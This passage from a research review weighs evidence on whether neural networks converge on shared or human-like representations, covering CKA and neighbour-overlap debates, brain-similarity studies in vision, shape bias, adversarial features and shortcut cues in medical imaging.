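That argument was informal, but Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of it in *Contravariance Theory*. They measure a task's difficulty for a layer by m, the smallest number of artificial neurons the layer needs to solve it. Suppose a linear formula converts one network's activity exactly into another's at two successive layers. If the earlier layer has d neurons, then at least a fraction m/d of them match individual neurons in the other network. For example, if the task needs 90 of the layer's 100 neurons, at least 90 percent of the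 layer's neurons match. A second theorem shows that if two networks of minimal size solve a sufficiently hard task and a linear formula relates their final layers, then linear formulas also relate all their earlier layers.

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is "probably inevitable". But their guarantee is much weaker when a network has more neurons than its task needs. If a task needs only 90 of a network's 1,000 neurons, only 9 percent of the neurons are guaranteed to match. Yet Huh and colleagues expect the *largest* networks to agree most. Both can be right about the same networks only if a preference for simple solutions makes large networks behave as if they had little spare capacity.

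### Natural abstractions

*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021), starts from the observation that most details of a thing make no difference far away from it. For example, a few quantities such as temperature and pressure summarize nearly everything about the gas in a balloon that matters outside it, and the paths of individual molecules hardly matter. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, most human concepts are short summaries of this kind, and many different kinds of minds will learn approximately the same ones. Wentworth argues that something like this has to be true fairly often for science to work as it does.

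Commenters on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* replied that a useful summary need not be the only one. One described traditional Polynesian navigators, who keep track of a voyage by imagining how a third island moves against the stars. These navigators have great difficulty understanding maps drawn from above, and Western anthropologists had just as much trouble understanding the navigators' method. Since both methods get a boat to its destination, human experts can evidently perform the same task with very different mental representations. There may therefore be no single "human-like" representation for a machine to share.

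A defender of the hypothesis answered that different minds need not learn all the same concepts. People on an island near the equator may never need the concept of snow. But natural concepts are supposed to be clearly separate from one another, so two minds that both have a concept of snow will have the same one. This version of the hypothesis resembles Sotala's prediction that only some of an AI's models will be like those of experts. It's also harder to refute, because a missing concept doesn't count against it.

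### Same neighbours, different distances

Neighbour overlap ignores how far apart things are. The most common alternative, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), takes account of every similarity at once. For each network, researchers make a table K in which the entry for items i and j is the product f(i) · f(j) of their two lists of numbers. They then adjust the table so that every row and column adds up to zero. If K and L are the adjusted tables of two networks,

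CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes this score as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. The score runs from 0 to 1 and stays the same if a network's whole representation is rotated or enlarged.

The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose that each of two systems describes five pictures with a single number:

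| Picture | System A | System B | Nearest neighbour in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | Dog |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | Cat |
| Car | 20 | 3 | Van |
| Van | 21 | 4 | Car |
| Aeroplane | 23 | 22 | Van |

System A separates animals from vehicles, while System B mainly separates the aeroplane from everything on the ground. Every picture still has the same nearest neighbour in both systems, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1, the maximum.

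When a system uses only one number per item, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. The averages are 13 and 6. The pictures differ from these by −13, −12, 7, 8 and 10 in System A and by −6, −5, −3, −2 and 16 in System B. Multiplying the paired differences and adding the results gives 261, and the sums of the squares are 526 and 330. Therefore

CKA = 261² / (526 × 330) ≈ 0.39

If we matched the pictures at random, both measures would average 0.25. The systems agree perfectly by one measure and only somewhat better than chance by the other. The overlap also depends on k, the number of neighbours counted for each picture. It falls to 0.8 when k is 2, because the car and the van both have the aeroplane as their second-nearest neighbour in System A but the dog in System B.

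Which measure matters more depends on what the representation is for. Two doctors who agree on which earlier patient a new one most resembles might choose the same treatment, even if they disagree about how close the resemblance is. Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They preferred neighbour overlap partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be important.

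In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer a possible explanation for why networks might agree on neighbours but not on distances. They suggest that a network represents an object roughly as the sum of its attributes, such as having wheels or being alive. Objects that share many attributes are close together in any good network, but networks can weight each attribute differently, which changes the distances. When the researchers separated the networks' activity into features of this kind, the features often agreed better across networks than the original activity did.

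### How much of the agreement is chance?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. One problem arises when a network uses far more values to describe each item than there are items. Even random representations then place all the items about equally far apart, so two networks with nothing in common have similar tables and therefore a high CKA. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level depends only on k and n.

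A second problem is that researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Two 30-layer networks have 900 such pairs. Larger models tend to have more layers and more values per layer, so both problems make them look more alike.

As a remedy, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures. They repeated the whole procedure 200 times, including the search for the best pair of layers, and took as their threshold t the score that only about 5 percent of the shuffled runs exceeded. They then converted the real score s into

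calibrated score = (s − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if s was below t. They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision network and a language model. Before calibration, the correlation between CKA and the capability of the language model was 0.86, and afterwards it was 0.45. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Networks did not come to agree on distances even between close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on who is near whom and on little else. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

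Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the calibration itself can remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA for a pair of layers is

√(D₁D₂) / (n − 1)

where D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the two layers, roughly the number of independent directions in which their activity varies. With 1,024 items, two layers of effective dimension 10 have a chance level of about 0.01, and two of dimension 300 have one of about 0.29. When researchers calibrate the highest score over all pairs, the threshold follows the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that produced the highest real score. If a larger model has one layer of very high dimension, calibration can therefore deduct far more from its score.

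Shi and colleagues measured how closely CKA followed the size of the language model in four families of models, before and after calibrating the highest score:

| Family | Correlation with size before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Comparing only the middle layers, or only the last ones, did not change the direction of the calibrated trend in any of the four families. Global convergence therefore remains an open question. The evidence for it is thin, partly because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons each include only three model sizes.

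The trend in neighbour overlap is also fragile. Huh and colleagues trimmed extreme values from the networks' activity before comparing it. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap changed from 0.84 to −0.92. The claim that networks agree more than chance would predict is much better supported than the claim that they agree more as they grow.

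Another criticism concerns the number of pictures. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that neighbour overlap between vision networks and language models collapses on larger sets unless k, the number of neighbours compared, also grows, and concluded that the networks share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues saw a similar fall with k fixed at 10, from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. But the ten nearest neighbours among 16,384 pictures are much closer than the ten nearest among 256, so the larger set tests finer distinctions. The overlap expected by chance also falls, from about 0.04 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from roughly twice the chance level to 14 times.

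*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues mixed up two questions, because the measures they compared differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two questions, the paper uses a measure that is global but ignores distances. It compares the systems' *minimum spanning trees*, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest network of links that joins all the items in a set. For the five pictures, the tree runs from cat to dog to car to van to aeroplane in both systems. The link from dog to car is 19 units long in System A and 2 in System B, but the measure counts only which items are linked, so the trees agree perfectly.

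After calibration, all 204 pairs of models agreed better than chance on both their neighbours (a local measure) and their spanning trees (a global one), and agreement on both generally grew with model size. You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared link if its length differed between the two models. The local and global scores kept 86 and 83 percent of their original values under a mild penalty, which takes off about 9 percent for a 10 percent difference in length, but only 39 and 35 percent under a penalty ten times as strong. The growth with size also weakened as the penalties became stricter. On this evidence, models share relations much more than distances, both locally and globally.

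The global half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because agreement on spanning trees is mostly agreement on nearest neighbours. A spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88 percent of the tree links that models shared.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether vision networks and language models rank all the distances in the same order and differ only in how they stretch them. After a simple linear adjustment, allowing any other stretching that preserved the order explained only about a tenth of a percent of the remaining disagreement, so the models differ in which things they represent as more alike. These differences in distance need not come from the data. They proved that, for a simple type of network, two training runs on the same examples can keep different distances, however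 many examples there are, because they started from different random weights.

### Untrained models agree even more

These studies mostly compare models as a whole. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether language models that represent a problem similarly also reason about it similarly. They gave 16 models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, 800 problems on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions.

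Fourteen of the models had an average CKA of 0.612 with one another, while untrained versions with random weights scored 0.864. Neighbour overlap was also higher without training, at 0.592 against 0.435. Chance would give an overlap of less than 0.01, so the high chance level of CKA can't be the whole explanation for the similarity of untrained models. Untrained language models have similar designs and receive the same text, which seems to be enough to make their internal activity alike. Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less alike as each develops its own way of processing the text.

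Given this result, a high CKA is not evidence that models have *learned* the same thing. Training may still give them something in common. Untrained models' representations may be similar because they encode superficial features of the text, such as its length or last word, while trained models' may be similar because they encode its meaning. Probes could hardly find most human chess concepts in AlphaZero before training, but a similarity score alone would not have revealed this. Still, if trained networks match no more closely than untrained ones, their similarity doesn't support the tendency claim.

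Usama and Chang next sorted the problems by how many of the 14 models solved them. The average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. (Raw CKA tends to be higher for smaller sets of items, so these figures aren't comparable with the 0.612 for all 800 problems.) Adding two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters left the gap about the same. Pairs of models that were both wrong also had more similar representations than pairs that were both right. Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention evenly over the text on problems they can't solve, which limits how much the models can differ.

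If models were converging on an accurate picture of reality, we would expect them to be most alike where they succeed. Mathematics was the only one of the four subjects to show this pattern clearly, with a CKA of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. In common sense, models were slightly more alike on hard problems, but the difference was negligible. Usama and Chang think mathematics stands out because arithmetic allows few correct methods, while a science question can have several good lines of reasoning. This is the contravariance principle again, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and it needs to be tested on other subjects with few correct methods, such as formal logic.

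The average CKA between models was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could tell whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that point. Usama and Chang take this to mean that models encode a problem similarly but compute the answer differently. The drop is hard to interpret, however, because the same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, so its size must depend heavily on how one divides the layers.

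They also trained probes to predict from one model's internal state whether its answer would be right, then tested them on other models. The probes were correct 66 percent of the time, barely better than the 62.9 percent achieved by always predicting the more common outcome. Removing the information the probes used changed between 1.5 and 5.5 percent of the models' answers. The experiment provides little evidence about whether models share the steps of their reasoning, because a sign that an answer will be right is different from the reasoning that leads to it.

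### Why agreement among machines is not agreement with experts

Even if all strong AI systems shared a single representation, it might not be the one that human experts have. The systems could be alike because of how they are built and trained, since most language models use a version of the same design and learn from overlapping text. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to make AI systems imitate people and that the available hardware favours certain designs. They think this could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

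Systems with a common origin can also share a weakness that people don't have. The ring strategy that beat KataGo also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and many image-recognition networks mistake a cat with elephant skin for an elephant.

You can't tell from a similarity score what the networks are responding to. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this with an old problem in philosophy. Suppose seeing a dog produces a certain state in someone's brain, and a horse in poor light occasionally produces the same state. The correlation alone doesn't establish whether the state stands for "dog" or for "dog, or horse in poor light". Philosophers often answer that it depends on what the rest of the system uses the state for. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying how a network uses its representations during a task.

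The same difficulty arises with ordinary photographs. A network that relies on outlines and one that relies on texture would both put cats near cats and elephants near elephants, so they could score highly on neighbour overlap even if they used no cues in common.

Huh and colleagues include one comparison with people. They arranged colours by how often pairs of them appear within a few pixels of each other in small photographs, and separately by how language models represent 20 colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive similarities between colours. The language models could have learned these similarities from human writing. The photographs are better evidence because nobody labelled them, although cameras record colour in a way that suits human eyes. But nearly everyone can see colours, so the comparison isn't evidence of how a radiologist or a chess master represents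 a difficult case.

Difficult cases are often rare, and machines agree less on rare cases, even with one another. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and other text models agreed most about common words. The effect was roughly what statisticians would expect if each model estimated a word's meaning from a limited number of examples, with an error inversely proportional to the square root of that number. If the same is true in other fields, agreement on typical cases will overstate agreement on the unusual ones for which people most need an expert.

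Huh and colleagues also limit their hypothesis to systems that must do many tasks well. They accept that a system built only to predict protein structure or to keep a car in its lane may do better with shortcuts, or with representations that have little to do with reality. Many machines that outperform human experts, including AlphaZero and KataGo, are specialized in this way, so the hypothesis does not cover them.

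A direct test would have to include human experts, who could judge how similar various cases are. Researchers could then compare those judgements with a machine's internal representations. If the machine represents the cases as experts do, it should match experts more closely than it matches beginners, and more closely than an untrained network matches experts. Neither Huh and colleagues nor the critics who reanalysed their measurements collected such judgements.

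## Do better image recognisers see more like people?

Vision comes closest to a direct test, because researchers have compared hundreds of networks with people and monkeys looking at similar pictures. Nearly everyone is an expert at recognising everyday objects, so the people in these studies count as experts even though they are not specialists. If human-like representations are necessary for high accuracy, the most accurate networks should all be human-like. Researchers can check this by plotting each network's accuracy against its similarity to people or monkeys.

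### Predicting the activity of a monkey's brain

Monkeys recognise objects largely with the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, an area late in the brain's visual pathway. Researchers record how strongly neurons there respond to a set of pictures and run the same pictures through a network. They then fit a simple formula, much like a linear probe, that predicts each neuron's response from the numbers at one layer of the network. The network's score is the correlation between predicted and real responses to pictures left out of the fitting. A neuron's response to the same picture varies a little each time, so researchers usually divide the score by the highest correlation that this variation allows.

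Early results were encouraging. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) found that the latest networks separated object categories as well as the recorded activity of neurons in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex did. The networks also predicted that activity better than earlier models did. Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that a network trained only to classify objects matched neural activity better than one trained directly to predict it.

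At first, more accurate networks also seemed more similar to the brain. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, cite an early analysis that found a correlation of 0.92 between how well networks classified pictures and how well they predicted the responses of neurons in inferotemporal (IT) cortex. Even then, the relation was weaker among the best networks.

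### The 2025 reversal

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that the trend has since reversed. They used three datasets, two from monkeys' brains and one from human behaviour.

Brain-Score is an online ranking of models by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. In this ranking, networks got better at predicting neurons' responses in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) as their accuracy at classifying pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose to about 70 percent. At that point they accounted for about half of the variation in the responses, and more accurate networks accounted for less.

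In the second set, monkeys looked at different points in the same photograph, which gave a map of the parts that made neurons respond. Linsley, Feng and Serre compared these maps with hundreds of networks from a public library. They measured the networks' accuracy on a version of ImageNet that five people had also labelled. The accuracy of 111 networks, or 30 percent, was within the human range, and four networks did better than people. Beyond the accuracy of a network called TResNet, similarity to the brain began to fall as accuracy rose. The fall was large enough that EVA-02, a 2023 network more accurate than people, predicted the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.

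For the third set, people played a game marking the parts of a picture that helped to identify the object. The researchers compared these human maps with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The closest match came from a network trained to resist tiny changes meant to mislead it, which captured about half of the variation in the human maps. The match dropped sharply among more accurate networks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the same trade-off between accuracy and similarity to people across 84 networks and three collections of human maps.

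Linsley, Feng and Serre suggest that larger networks have learned to use cues that are difficult for a biological visual system to use, including background textures, statistics of the whole picture and printed labels. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* gives the example of networks that rely on watermarks. Such cues may be valuable in fields like biomedical imaging, but they make the networks worse models of the brain.

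The amount of training data helped to predict how brain-like the less accurate networks were, but among the more accurate ones, neither the amount of data nor the network's size or design did. Linsley, Feng and Serre take this as a sign that the methods behind recent progress have nothing to do with how primates see. However, if the more accurate networks are all about equally brain-like, there is little variation for any factor to explain.

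The second data set, which Linsley and colleagues used in 2023, also covers few images. It comes from 95 neurons in two monkeys, and each monkey saw only 14 photographs, though from as many as 256 points of fixation. Researchers chose the recording sites because neurons there responded to faces, although those neurons also responded to other things. The trend lines in the 2025 paper follow the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy. The best of a few networks will usually match less closely than the best of many, so the lines could fall partly because fewer networks reach the highest accuracies.

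### A fall or a plateau?

Networks from a public library differ in many ways at once. To separate these influences, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks from scratch, varying their size and the number of training pictures. They compared the networks with recordings from four visual areas of the brain, and with the mistakes that primates make when they confuse one object with another. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they fitted these two curves:

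similarity to behaviour = 1 − 1.4 C^−0.06

similarity to the brain = 0.48 − 0.55 C^−0.16

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. According to these formulas, going from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations raises similarity to behaviour from 0.30 to 0.47, but similarity to the brain only from 0.39 to 0.44. They also imply that similarity to the brain can never exceed 0.48. Similarity to behaviour approaches 1, but so slowly that reaching 0.9 would take around 10³² operations, far more than anyone has used to train a model. Neither curve is reliable that far beyond the data.

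Gokce and Schrimpf found that similarity to the brain levels off rather than falls. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) found that it kept rising. They trained versions of DINOv3, a network from Meta that learns from pictures without labels, and compared them with scans of people's brains. The average correlation rose from 0.096 for a network with 21 million parameters to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. These figures are low partly because they average over much of the brain, not just the areas for vision. The gain is consistent but small for a fiftyfold increase in size. It was largest in areas far from the first stages of vision, and those areas also took the most training to match.

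*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It covers over 600 networks and eight sets of brain data from monkeys and people, including the recordings in which the reversal first appeared. Similarity to the brain again levelled off, and twelve larger networks, some trained on up to 2.2 billion pictures, ended up near the same plateau. Among networks that were at least 40 percent accurate, higher accuracy still went with greater similarity to the brain, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.72 for two collections of training pictures.

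That result does not quite refute Linsley, Feng and Serre. The cut-off of 40 percent is well below the 70 percent at which they saw the trend turn, so the overall correlation could stay positive even if similarity fell among the most accurate networks. The networks in this part of the analysis also learned from at most 1.4 million pictures, whereas many of the most accurate networks learn from far more. Still, the evidence for a plateau is now better than the evidence for a general fall. Even a plateau is a problem for the necessity claim, because networks that already recognise objects well can evidently become more accurate without becoming much more like a brain.

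### Texture and shape

Brain data alone can't show which cues a network uses. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures such as the cat with elephant skin, and found that standard networks relied more on texture than on shape. When they trained a network on photographs with textures taken from random paintings, it relied more on shape and became more accurate and robust.

The test now has 1,200 pictures in 16 categories. A network's *shape bias* is

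shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

and ignores every answer that matches neither cue. A network can therefore get a perfect score by recognising a few shapes and answering the rest with nonsense. People score 0.96.

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) compared people with several large networks. OpenCLIP learned from two billion pictures with captions. ViT-22B is a classifier with 22 billion parameters. Imagen was built to generate pictures, but researchers found a way to make it classify them. The second and third columns cover 17 sets of distorted or otherwise unusual pictures.

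| | Shape bias | Accuracy | Agreement with people's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP with blurred pictures | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.37 |

Wolff and colleagues proposed that Imagen is so human-like because it shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes the fine detail that carries most of the texture. This is simpler than the explanation of some other researchers, who thought it was because Imagen had learned to generate pictures. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, without retraining it, its shape bias rose from 0.60 to the human level.

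People in these experiments saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. At such short exposures, the eye and early visual processing also lose fine detail, and the best blur for the network roughly matched this loss. This is a fair test in Firestone's sense because it puts people and machine under similar limits. It showed that OpenCLIP could already use shape, but favoured texture more when its pictures were sharper than those people get.

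The blur also reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy by six percentage points, to exactly the human average. There is a mathematical reason to expect some conflict between accuracy and human-like errors. The last column of the table uses a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

where p is the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and e is the share that chance would produce given how accurate each of them is. Suppose that a person and a network are each right 72 percent of the time. If their errors were unrelated, e would be about 60 percent. A κ of 0.37 would then mean that they are right or wrong together on about 75 percent of the pictures. But if the network were always right, both p and e would be 72 percent and κ would be zero. A perfect recogniser cannot share people's mistakes, whatever cues it uses.

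Wolff and colleagues go further and argue that a machine with superhuman accuracy is "bound to use features that humans do not use". That doesn't follow, because a machine can also beat people by applying the same cues more consistently, as Goldberg's equations did with the clinicians they modelled. To show that networks use different cues, researchers need to isolate those cues.

### Learning from patterns that people cannot see

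Tiny, invisible changes to a picture can fool a network. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who wrote *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), suspected that these changes contained real information, though many researchers had regarded the effect as a malfunction.

Researchers took small photographs in ten categories and altered each one very slightly, so that a trained network assigned it to a different, randomly chosen category. They then labelled each photograph with that category. To a person, the results looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified about 63 percent of normal photographs, where guessing would give 10 percent.

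The new network could only have learned this from the faint patterns, so those patterns must also occur in normal photographs and help to predict what is in them. In a harder version, the researchers labelled each image with the category that followed its true one on the list, so a network that relied on the visible objects would consistently get normal photographs wrong. The network still got about 44 percent of them right.

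This is strong evidence that a network can recognise objects from cues that people do not notice. It does not show that such cues are enough for human-level accuracy, since a network trained on the original photographs did much better. The cues are not shortcuts in the usual sense, because they still worked on new photographs of the same kind. But they make a network easy to fool, since someone can change them without changing anything a person would see.

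### What a good prediction proves

Networks can predict brain activity despite using such different cues. Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, argue that even networks that have little in common with biological vision can make good predictions. Different cues tend to occur together in natural photographs, so a network that detects one can predict the activity of a brain that responds to another.

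Suppose a neuron responds to the outline of a cat and an artificial neuron responds to fur. Each feature appears in half of a set of photographs, and the two features are both present or both absent in 95 percent of the set. The correlation between the two neurons is then 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90, although they respond to different things. The correlation would be zero in a set where every combination of outline and fur was equally common.

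Some of the similarity doesn't require training. In Raugel and colleagues' experiment, the largest network scored about a third as well with random weights as it did after training. Gokce and Schrimpf found that some designs matched the brain fairly well before any training.

Bowers and colleagues want researchers to change one feature at a time and to explain the many findings psychologists have already collected. In a later paper they connect this with severe testing, which *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses. A claim passes a severe test only if it would probably have failed had it been false. A network could predict responses to ordinary photographs while using different cues from a brain, so predicting them is not a severe test of whether the two use the same cues. Pictures in which shape and texture conflict are a more severe test.

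Defenders of the networks replied that the critics had no better model. Many psychological theories explain only one effect and cannot process a photograph, whereas a network has to produce an answer for any picture. In some areas, networks are already better than professors of cognitive neuroscience at predicting which pictures a part of the brain will respond to. Supporters of Brain-Score also said that they could add the critics' experiments to their tests.

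Experiments that use networks to control brain activity offer a stronger reply. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to design artificial pictures to activate particular neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. Many of the neurons responded more strongly to these pictures than to any natural photograph the researchers had tried. Cues that go together in photographs need not go together in such pictures, so this result is harder to explain as a coincidence. But the experiment tested single neurons in an intermediate visual area, not how a whole animal recognises objects.

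Bowers and colleagues replied that they also expected deep networks to be important in modelling human vision, but still thought many claims about the match were unjustified. The other side now largely agrees with them on the narrower point. Gokce and colleagues write that better predictions of brain activity do not by themselves establish a shared mechanism. The plateau and the reversal therefore describe how well networks predict brain activity, and are only indirect evidence about the cues or steps that networks share with people.

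### Making networks more human-like on purpose

Comparing existing networks can't show whether being human-like improves performance, because the networks also differ in many other ways. A better test is to make a network more human-like and see how its performance changes.

Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to classify pictures while basing their decisions on the parts that people had marked as important, using marks for about 200,000 pictures. These networks predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons better than any of the 135 others did, and their accuracy remained high. A network can therefore use human-like cues and still perform well, at least at this level.

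Training directly on brain data slightly reduced accuracy. When Gokce and colleagues adjusted one network to predict brain recordings, its similarity score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy fell from 78.3 to 76.9 percent. The same happened with four other networks.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, got a more positive result by training networks on how people judge similarity. In their data, people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. A network can do the same task if we take the product Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ of its lists of numbers for two pictures as their similarity. The probability that it picks picture k as the odd one out is then

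P(k) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

so k is the likely choice when the other two pictures are much alike.

Muttenthaler and colleagues had too few human judgements to retrain a large network directly, so they first adjusted the representations of one network, the teacher, until its choices resembled people's. The teacher's choices matched people's 61.7 percent of the time. Because people disagree with one another, the highest possible rate is about 66.7 percent. The researchers then used the teacher to generate judgements for a very large number of new triplets, and trained other networks to give the same judgements.

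They tested the results on new judgements from 473 people. The original networks had the most trouble with broad distinctions, such as grouping two animals that look nothing alike. One network represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits, apparently because of their colour, texture or background. On these distinctions, the networks originally agreed with the majority of people 36 to 57 percent of the time, where guessing would give 33 percent. After training they agreed 66 to 69 percent of the time, more often than the average person, who agreed with the majority 62 percent of the time. The networks also became less certain about the triplets that took people longer to judge.

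When *Nature* published the work in November 2025, Google DeepMind (2025), where several of the researchers worked, said that the method made networks more robust and better at generalising. The tests mostly support this:

- **Learning from one example:** The researchers gave each network a single labelled picture per category. Performance improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and picture collection. On pictures of pets, one network became 2.7 times as accurate.
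- **Changed conditions:** All the networks improved on tests where the training and test pictures show different varieties of the same broad category.
- **Difficult photographs:** On natural photographs chosen because networks tend to get them wrong, accuracy rose for every network, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

This is the best evidence from vision that human-likeness can help performance, not just be compatible with it. It fits the idea that a learner with few examples needs a good way of organising what it already knows. People seem to have this advantage. *Immediate generalisation in humans but a generalisation lag in deep neural networks* compared people and networks given the same examples and feedback. The networks often learned from as few examples as people did, but first picked up details specific to the training pictures and only later learned what applied to new ones. People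 could apply what they learned to new pictures from the start.

The human judgements may not account for all of the improvement, because the networks also learned from a large teacher model that already encoded a great deal about pictures. The tests also use categories that people invented, such as pets and flowers. This favours networks that group pictures as people do, because they can learn such categories more easily from one example. They would not have this advantage if the right answer depended on a difference that people had never noticed.

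## Can a machine match experts by using signs that experts do not use?

Medical images contain differences that specialists had missed. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues trained a network on photographs of the retina labeled with facts from the patients' records. The network learned to tell men's eyes from women's very accurately, which eye doctors did not know how to do. It also estimated age well and predicted, much less reliably, which patients would have a heart attack or another major cardiac event within five years. If a network can reach expert level with such cues alone, the cues experts use are not necessary, but a network may also be accurate because it relies on a shortcut.

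### Telling a missed cue from a shortcut

A valid cue comes from the thing the network is supposed to predict, while a shortcut comes from the circumstances of data collection. Researchers can tell them apart by testing the network under new circumstances, such as at other hospitals or with different instruments. If the network remains accurate, the cue is more likely to be valid.

Suppose a network learns to detect pneumonia from 1,000 X-rays at each of two hospitals, where each X-ray is from a different patient. At the first hospital, 300 patients have pneumonia, and at the second only 20 do. The network recognises the first hospital by a mark in the corner of the X-ray, and it labels every patient there "pneumonia" and everyone else "healthy". It correctly labels 300 of the 320 sick patients (94 percent) and 980 of the 1,680 healthy ones (58 percent). The average of the two rates is 76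 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. But the network cannot distinguish sick patients from healthy ones within either hospital, because it gives every patient there the same label.

John Zech and colleagues found a similar problem in 2018. Their networks for detecting pneumonia often did worse on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images. Networks could also identify the hospital almost perfectly, partly from the metal marker that technicians use to show left and right. Poplin and colleagues tested their network on new patients, but those patients' photographs came from the same sources as the training photographs, so the test could not rule out every shortcut.

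Passing a test at a new hospital isn't conclusive either. A chest drain is a good sign of a collapsed lung in any hospital, but only because a doctor has already found the collapse and treated it. A network that relies on drains would pass the test and then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Conversely, a valid cue can fail at a new hospital if the scanner there is too coarse to record it. The test therefore has to vary the conditions that will matter when people use the system.

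Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that neural networks can identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans, which radiologists cannot do. The networks stayed accurate on images from other hospitals, so marks left by particular hospitals can't be the main explanation. The researchers also checked features that differ on average between groups, such as body mass and breast density, and none came close to explaining the result. The networks could still identify race from images filtered so heavily that people could not recognise them as X-rays.

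A cue that is valid for one task can be a shortcut for another. For example, a network trained to find a disease could use signs of race as a stand-in for how often doctors had diagnosed the disease in each group. It would then fail wherever doctors diagnose differently.

These studies are good evidence that images contain information people don't use. They are weaker evidence against the claim that expert-level performance requires human-like representations, because a counterexample needs a task that experts are good at, and nobody trains to read sex or race from a scan.

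### Thousands of weak signs

Nobody has identified which cue in X-rays indicates a patient's race, and there may be no single one. In some other data, researchers can list the cues. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel studied tens of thousands of volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes, the pages and products they had endorsed. The researchers condensed the table of who liked what into a short list of numbers for each person, then fitted simple equations to predict personal traits.

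The equations predicted sexual orientation, ethnicity and political party well, and personality less well. Few of the gay men had liked pages explicitly about being gay, so the predictions rested mostly on many weaker cues, such as tastes in music and television. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell found that predictions of personality from Likes matched people's own questionnaire answers better than their friends' ratings did.

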